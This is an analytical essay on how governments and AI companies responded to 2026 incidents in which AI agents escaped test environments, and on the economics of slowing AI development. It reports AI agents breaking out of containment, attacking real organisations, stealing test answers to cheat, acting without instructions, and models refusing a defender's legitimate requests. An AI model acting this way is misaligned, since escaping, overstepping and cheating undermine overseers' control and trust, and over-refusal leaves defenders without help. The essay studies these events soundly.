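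The break-in was only part of the reason. OpenAI also had early evidence that another model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. The framework had committed the company to pausing development at that point, according to Fortune (2026). This is fairly close to the fire drill that Yudkowsky's reader suggested, because OpenAI had chosen the warning sign in advance and responded when it appeared. But companies can weaken such promises, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with a similar commitment to stop training models it could not control, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

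The first pause was also short. OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, less than three weeks after the announcement, as Fortune (2026) reported. The pause was useful because the company used it to isolate its test systems better and monitor far more of its training, but OpenAI didn't have to give up the product.

The second pause came on 25 September, a few hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes one case in which agents collected public information from the financial regulator's website and then, without instructions, posted it elsewhere. The agencies found no sign that anything secret had leaked, but OpenAI still stopped training its latest models. It promised to resume only when it was confident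 in additional safeguards, and it expected to pause again.

OpenAI stopped over a much milder incident, which suggests that July's break-in had changed how it treated warnings. But in both cases OpenAI decided when to stop, what counted as safe enough, and when to start again. No law required it to stop, and no outside body had to approve the restart.

### What governments did

In the table, "discussed" means that someone proposed or planned a measure, "adopted" means that governments agreed to it, and "enforced" means that officials used a legal power.

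| Date in 2026 | Response | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Discussed |
| August | The European Commission sends questions to more than 30 AI companies | Enforced, but only as requests for information |
| Late September | Presidents Trump and Xi agree to share information on AI dangers | Adopted as a political agreement |
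| October | The Commission sends further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic | Enforced, but only as requests for information |
| Early December | Three major proposals to regulate frontier AI are pending in Congress | Discussed |
| December or January | The Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic | Discussed |

A draft bill from Lieu, a Democrat, and Moran, a Republican, would require large developers to be able to slow down or switch off their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security orders it. Lieu and Moran cited the Hugging Face break-in as evidence, but their draft is dated 13 July, before either OpenAI or Hugging Face had disclosed it. Developers would also have to report serious incidents, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI,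 the reporting requirement applies only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's models escaped during a structured test, so the bill might not require a company to report another break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

The agreement with China was more than many people would have expected from two rivals. But soon afterwards Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because, he said, other people wanted to stop its progress while it was ahead of China. Exchanging information could still be valuable if it covered real incidents, which governments now often learn about from company announcements.

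The three proposals pending in December go further than Lieu's. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

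Requiring approval before release worked for drugs, but it would have done little about OpenAI's prototype, because the company never intended to release it. Evaluators inside the company might have noticed that the test was badly contained. All of these proposals also face a deadline, because any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

The American government can move much faster when it uses powers it already has. In June, before the break-in, Amazon found a way around the safeguards on Fable, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos model. The administration imposed export controls on both models, and Anthropic had to disable them for everyone, including its own employees. Officials lifted the controls two weeks later, after Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards. This enforcement took days instead of years, but it dealt with misuse by customers.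 The administration also denies that it is running a licensing system, so companies can't easily predict when it will step in again.

### Whether the AI Act covers a laboratory

The European Union already had a law, the AI Act, and only needed to use it. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was talking to both companies by 31 July, two days before it gained the power to fine them. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, describes the questions the Commission sent in August as its first regulatory move under the Act.

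Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over some documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. Officials asked, among other things, whether companies run their models in environments the models can't escape. The Commission was still assessing the replies as of 6 December. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January.

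The AI Act exempts research, including testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both companies' models were taking part in tests when they broke into other organisations, so some lawyers think the Act does not cover the incidents, however serious they were. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents whether the Act applies as the main uncertainty in the case.

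Officials could instead argue that the companies failed in their duty to assess and reduce the risks of their most powerful models, and cite the break-ins as evidence. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, similarly warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house exempts it from the law.

The argument for applying the Act looks stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the prototype. OpenAI had made Sol widely available on 9 July, a week before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so it is harder to argue that Sol had not reached the market. Companies test their models with weakened safeguards because they don't yet know what the models can do, so a broad exemption would leave a serious gap. But if the Act does exempt this testing, European legislators will have to change it, which could take years.

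### What slowed governments down

Voters reward politicians for solving visible problems. In a 2009 study of American counties, the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. They estimated that each dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Members of the House of Representatives face voters every two years, and a law that prevented an AI disaster would give them no visible result to show. Campaign money from groups that favour AI safety may weaken this obstacle, but it is too early to tell.

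Companies also have to pay for safeguards before anyone benefits, and they know how much they are paying. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The people who would benefit are spread across the world and mostly don't know that they are at risk. A company that pays for stronger safeguards worries that a competitor won't.

Governments depended heavily on what companies chose to tell them. Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April, but the company didn't notice them until July, when OpenAI's announcement led it to look. The two affected organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed either. OpenAI promised a full technical report on the Hugging Face break-in but at first gave no date, according to Fortune (2026). ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clem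 Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, had to ask publicly for "radical transparency" even though his company was the victim.

Voluntary disclosure worked better than the industry's critics might have expected, since four rival companies admitted embarrassing failures within about two months. But it may not last if European regulators fine the companies that came forward and never learn about those that kept quiet, because other companies will see that staying quiet is safer. A legal duty to report would put honest and secretive companies on a more equal footing.

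Rivalry between countries made it harder to argue for restraint, as Trump's remark about brakes shows, and harder to decide what to restrict. During the attack, American models refused to help Hugging Face analyse it, because a defender's requests can look very similar to an attacker's. The company turned to a Chinese model that it could download and run itself. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) discusses this reliance. The US government might want to limit downloadable models that are good at hacking, but American companies may need them for protection. Robert Trager told Kahn and Forlini that "disarming people creates an obligation to defend them", so governments that restrict these models might have to provide that protection themselves.

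The last obstacle, and the closest to what Yudkowsky described, is that experts couldn't agree on what the incidents meant. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, saw clear evidence that society doesn't know how to build such agents safely. Jake Williams, a cybersecurity researcher, suspected that OpenAI had simply failed to control its own test. Others heard a boast about how capable the models were. In late July, Platformer's columnist complained in *A big week for AI denialism* that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications. He discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

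Anthropic considered its own incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, which seems mostly fair. The models were following instructions to attack a target, and staff had given them false information about where they were. But Opus 4.7 kept going after it recognised a real company, while the research model stopped, so the models' behaviour mattered as well as the setup. The case for misalignment is stronger at OpenAI, whose models broke out of a closed environment and stole answers to cheat on a test, because poor security explains how they were able to do this but not why they tried.

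This disagreement matters a lot to researchers, who need to know whether to change how they train models or how they contain them. Governments have much less reason to wait for an answer, because requiring secure test environments, outside inspection and prompt reports of escapes makes sense whichever explanation is right.

So far the evidence supports parts of both views. The incidents made it respectable to voice alarm, and by September the heads of several leading AI companies were calling for a slower pace, which is more than Yudkowsky's essay would suggest. But less than five months after OpenAI's announcement, no government is known to have adopted a new binding law in response. The American drug law passed less than three months after the first big newspaper story. That comparison is a little harsh, because Kefauver had a three-year head start and thousands of babies had been harmed.

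### Whether the same obstacles slowed action on present harms

Several of these obstacles also delayed the response to near-term harms. Legislators mostly ignored early warnings about sexual deepfakes and cloned voices until there were victims. Screening DNA orders costs suppliers money now for a benefit that nobody would see. Uncertainty about AI's role has held back help for young workers.

Rivalry between states mattered much less. No country gains an advantage by letting schoolboys make fake nudes of their classmates, and European police have helped American prosecutors act against websites that publish such images. Competition with China did affect present harms indirectly, because it was one of the Trump administration's reasons for opposing AI regulation.

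Dependence on company disclosure was also a smaller problem, though not a trivial one. A girl whose classmates share a fake picture of her usually finds out, and her parents can complain to the school, the police and their representative. Politicians' focus on the next election can even help at that stage, because they can get credit for helping a victim voters have heard of. The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act by 409 votes to 2.

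The harm from deepfakes and chatbots eventually removed some of the obstacles to action, because victims and their families, such as Megan Garcia, could sue and campaign. But at least two of the three organisations that Claude broke into hadn't noticed the break-ins, so they couldn't campaign about them.

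## Slowing down or accelerating

If the danger turned out to be exaggerated, requiring secure test environments and prompt reports of escapes would do fairly little harm, but slowing AI development could do a great deal. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asked the whole industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). But he also mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If advanced AI speeds up medicine, any delay will put more families in that position. However, if developing AI too quickly causes people to lose control of it, far more people could die.

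Slowing AI development might reduce long-term risks by giving researchers time to learn how to control more capable systems. It wouldn't stop near-term harms from tools people can already download, such as a schoolboy making a fake nude of a classmate. Schools and labour ministries would have longer to adapt, but patients would wait longer for cures and poor countries for growth. A delay could also increase the risk of catastrophe if only careful developers slow down, because a less careful one may then build dangerous systems first.

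### Four ways to change the pace

People who want to change the pace of AI have at least four different policies in mind.

| Policy | What would stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Training of more powerful systems, for a set time | Companies may simply catch up afterwards |
| Pacing | Nothing completely, but capabilities would grow more slowly so that safety work could keep up | Someone has to judge whether safety work has kept up |
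| Ban on superintelligence | Development of AI far beyond human ability | Nobody knows exactly where to draw the line |
| Defensive technology first | Nothing | The same tools may help attackers |

Amodei thinks the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023 made little sense, because models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own. He compares pausing then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But he says the pacing he wants "does not mean halting model training".

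In October 2025 the same institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports building it. Under such a ban, a hospital could still use AI to read scans. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a much wider ban. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), it would also cover the computers that advanced AI needs and research into better algorithms, though they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

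Putting defensive technology first needn't slow anything down. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for speeding up tools that protect people more than they help attackers, such as vaccines, air filters and more secure software. Anthropic did something similar when it gave Claude Mythos to defenders weeks before the public got it. This is a good approach to hackers and viruses, but it is harder to say what would defend people against an AI system more capable than they are, other than another such system they could trust.

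### What a year's delay would have to achieve

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or roughly 0.7%. Suppose that advanced AI would end those deaths, and that the danger is a catastrophe that kills everyone. A year's delay then costs 60 million lives. For people now alive, it breaks even if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by

$$\frac{60\text{ million}}{8.2\text{ billion}} \approx 0.7\text{ percentage points}$$

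A delay that reduced the risk from 5% to 4% would be worthwhile, but one that reduced it only to 4.5% would not.

The answer changes a lot if AI would prevent fewer deaths, or if people who haven't been born yet also count. The last column of this table adds 100 billion future people, about as many as would be born in 750 years at today's rate.

| Deaths that AI would prevent | Break-even cut in risk, counting only people now alive | Break-even cut, counting future people too |
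|---|---|---|
| All | 0.73 points | 0.055 points |
| A tenth | 0.073 points | 0.0055 points |

Superforecasters estimated a 0.38% risk of extinction by 2100. On that estimate, if AI would end all deaths, delaying it by a year wouldn't be worthwhile for people now alive, even if the delay removed the risk entirely. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the delay would have to remove about a fifth of the risk to be worthwhile. AI experts estimated a 3% risk. On their estimate, the delay would have to remove about a quarter of the risk if AI would end all deaths, and about a fortieth if it would prevent a tenth of them.

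The same method shows how long to wait. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it cuts the risk by more than the break-even amount. Suppose the risk starts at 10% and safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year.

| Share of the risk removed each year | Best wait if AI would end all deaths | Best wait if AI would prevent a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 years | 3 years |
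| 30% | 4 years | 11 years |
| 3% | None | 47 years |

When research is very slow, it may be best to go ahead immediately or to wait half a lifetime, depending on how much good AI would do.

This arithmetic counts every death equally. Most people who die in a given year are old, and a cure for heart disease might give them ten more years, whereas a catastrophe would take about 40 from the average person. Counting years of life would reduce the break-even figure to a quarter of its value. But if AI also reversed ageing, an 80-year-old might gain as much as anyone, and the figure would hardly fall. The arithmetic also assumes that the delay reduces the risk. If it mainly gives a less careful developer time to catch up, there is no reduction in risk to offset the deaths.

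### Why Bostrom reached two different answers

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom imagined that people would eventually settle the galaxies near ours. He estimated that, even if the settlers were ordinary humans, each second of delay would mean that 100 trillion people never lived. Avoiding extinction would still matter more than settling sooner, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of a few years would lose a tiny fraction of that future, while extinction would lose all of it. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so someone who wants as much happiness as possible, no matter who enjoys it, should accept a delay of that length to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

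Bostrom's 2026 paper counts only people who are already alive. They have about 40 years left on average. If AI kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, he calculates, they could expect about 1,400. Suppose the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Launching it increases life expectancy if

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

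Bostrom doesn't recommend launching a system with a 90% chance of killing everyone, because people can instead wait while researchers make it safer. In his models, the best delay is usually no more than a few years, but it is longer if people care less about the distant future or dislike gambling with the life they have. He also expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks or months after a system is ready, when researchers can study it directly. The best plan is therefore often to develop AI quickly, then pause briefly before deploying it widely.

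People would also disagree about timing for selfish reasons. An 80-year-old with cancer has little to lose from faster AI development, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait. Giving extra weight to people who are badly off, as many public policies do, shortens the best delay.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. This is a little unfair, because Bostrom recommends waiting in many of his scenarios. But much of the paper's case for moving quickly comes from Bostrom's decision to leave out future generations, and many parents would give up some of their own years so that their children could have a future. An introduction to an online version of the paper advises readers not to fixate on the numbers, and notes that it leaves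 out the aim of minimising existential risk.

A more practical problem with the plan to pause just before deployment is that it relies on the finished system staying contained while people study it, and OpenAI's agents broke out during a test. A short pause at that stage would be much safer if developers had already learned to contain their models.

### Economic growth and gradual adoption

Charles Jones, whose later work on safety spending found that a 1% risk could justify large sums, first considered how much risk people should accept for economic growth. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), AI raises growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to use it before switching it off for good. Another year is worthwhile if

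$$\frac{\text{growth rate}}{\text{yearly risk}} > \frac{\text{value of a year of life}}{\text{a year's consumption}}$$

The left side is 10 and the right side is about 6 in the United States, so society should start using AI. The right side rises as people get richer, because their lives become more valuable relative to what they buy. Society should stop using AI when the right side reaches 10. How soon this happens depends on how quickly people lose interest in extra consumption.

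| How quickly extra consumption loses its appeal | Years of using AI | Income at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 40 | 55 times as high | 33% |
| Faster | 4.5 | 1.6 times as high | 4% |
| Faster still | 2.4 | 1.3 times as high | 2% |

Whether people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction or almost none therefore depends on a seemingly technical assumption about their tastes. If the yearly risk were 2%, the left side would be 5 and society should never start. Bostrom notes that the acceptable risk rises greatly if AI also reduces mortality. Someone who already has a comfortable house gains little from a second one, but would still like another ten healthy years.

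Jones assumes that the yearly risk stays the same and that people can switch AI off when they choose. The first assumption leaves out the main reason to delay, which is that research might reduce the risk. People worried about loss of control doubt the second assumption.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models how quickly industries should adopt a powerful technology that might turn out to be harmful. The model assumes that some industries can't stop using the technology after a disaster, and that people learn more about the danger over time. The best policy is then to adopt it slowly at first and faster as years without a disaster build confidence. If the damage would grow with the technology's power, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Companies adopt too quickly when others bear some of the damage, and one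 rule for every industry usually can't correct this. For example, a film studio could reasonably start using AI years before an electricity grid does.

This is sensible advice about the use of AI, but it applies less well to loss of control. An AI agent that escapes from a laboratory can do damage before any industry has adopted it. Years without a disaster are also reassuring only if the next systems resemble the earlier ones.

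### The dispute of September 2026

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He had two reasons for alarm. One was that, since about the summer, AI had been speeding up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

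His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it, with roughly the access of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, China above all.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to let evaluators in too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", although *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

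President Trump rejected calls to slow AI development, calling the warnings "a hoax" and telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium because he believed it would let China overtake America, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He wanted technology companies to take the lead in making AI safer.

### Whether the companies were helping themselves

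Critics questioned the companies' motives. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning he wanted rules that would hold back newer rivals. Sacks also thought the companies feared lawsuits if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said the plan would stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

In June, Anthropic called for a coordinated pause a week after confidentially filing for a stock-market listing, and some observers suspected hype, according to Fortune (2026). A company near the front of a race can also benefit if everyone slows down, because it keeps its position. When Sacks made a similar charge in August, Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to support rules that slow the leading companies and exempt smaller ones (Fortune, 2026).

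Trump's own argument is hard to reconcile with the charge of self-interest. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If the rules would bankrupt Anthropic, they can't also protect it. Sacks's point about lawsuits is probably partly right, but liability is meant to make companies careful.

Sacks made a better point when he told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down, since each of them could have done so alone. Amodei answers that a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. That fear is reasonable, but any company can use it to justify carrying on. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz makes a related criticism in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic hopes its rivals will adopt its safety practices, which works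 best if it is ahead, but by staying ahead it also pushes them to go faster.

On 29 September Trump brought the industry's leaders to the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation. Trump called it "morally binding", meaning nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei signed but called it only "a start".

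### What the companies had changed by December

Anthropic had started to change before Amodei's essay. By 1 September it had paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In October it agreed to an outside assessment by METR. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes two more measures that Amodei announced on 30 November. Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build more capable ones. The company had also recently paused general releases of new frontier models, and said it had used the extra time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

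OpenAI had twice paused training after its agents misbehaved, and Altman postponed the company's stock-market listing until 2027 or later. Google and xAI had at least signed the accord.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". It proposed a law that would require testing, embedded evaluators and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, several times longer than the one Amodei's own company had adopted. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated how much time such waiting periods would add if developers applied them to each new model throughout AI's takeoff.

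| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all desk work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are the middle results of very uncertain forecasts. Lifland's model counts the six-week training delay as only two or three days, because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime. He thinks that figure is slightly too low. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he welcomes the 14-day wait as useful practice but wants much more.

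Häggström (2026) was harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had compared the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and now wrote that Amodei was offering to slow to 85. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that AI needed six more generations to become superintelligent. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then add only 12 weeks.

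A wait of two to four weeks does little to slow AI, but even a small reduction in risk would justify it. Even if AI would end all deaths, the wait would break even if it cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.03 to 0.06 percentage points. It could therefore be worthwhile on fairly low estimates of the risk, if researchers use the time well.

### Whether anyone could check

Outsiders cannot see whether a company's researchers are leaving a new model alone for 14 days. Amodei's solution is the embedded evaluators, who would have offices, access badges and company laptops, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) explains. Bank supervisors sometimes work this way. METR's study of Anthropic showed that outsiders can learn important things, such as how much AI was speeding up the company's progress. But because of Anthropic's redactions, readers had to trust METR on much of it.

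Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that agree to hold back their products may be breaking it. Amodei thinks some forms of coordination would need government support. Altman said OpenAI could work on safety without waiting for an exemption.

Checking compliance is much harder between countries that distrust each other, but it has worked before. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years outside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, checking what came through the gates, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no such inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous germ-weapons programme after signing it. Germ weapons are also harder to detect than missiles leaving a factory, because a laboratory that makes them can look like a vaccine plant.

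AI falls somewhere in between. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town, so satellites and sales records could show roughly how much computing power a country has. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the models they train, so that inspectors could later check what a developer had done. But satellite images can't distinguish a data centre that trains models from one that runs them for customers, and they can't detect better algorithms. If training algorithms keep improving 2.5-fold a year, as Bengio and colleagues estimated, a treaty that capped computing power would still allow effective computing power to grow about 16-fold in three years.

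The mildest slowdowns may therefore be the hardest to verify. If two countries agreed to shut down their largest data centres, each could watch the other's power use fall. But to check a 14-day wait, American inspectors would have to read a Chinese company's internal records, and Chinese inspectors would have to read Anthropic's.

### Whether a slowdown would hold between America and China

Amodei suggests that the United States and China start with the easier step of banning a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as helping people make biological weapons. A harder agreement would require tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. Amodei compares this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each side keep enough to deter the other. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast"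 to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage.

The first reactions were discouraging. Trump called the campaign for a slowdown a conspiracy that helps China, while Chinese state media called it an American strategy to contain China, according to *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026). European governments said halting AI was not an option. But later that month the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

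The United States could slow down alone for about as long as its lead over China lasts. Amodei thinks the lead leaves room for reasonable precautions, and wants to preserve it by keeping advanced chips out of China. Restricting chips would allow more time for safety work, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to see talk of restraint as an attempt to contain China. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead will last. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume research as slowly as America could without losing.

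A pause of this kind would need a deadline, because China might drag out the talks while it caught up. But if America refuses to slow down, China has little reason to do so either. The disagreement is largely about how long safety research will take. If a year or two is enough, America might manage most of it alone. If it takes a decade, only an agreement with China could provide the time.

An agreement would also depend on what both governments believe about the danger. If leaders think the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world, each has a strong reason to cheat. If they think nobody could control it, they would see cheating as a danger to themselves too, and even imperfect inspections might be enough. When Trump said "whoever wins AI, wins", he assumed that the winner would stay in control. The hotline could help test that assumption if both governments used it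 to report their own escaped agents as well as each other's attacks.
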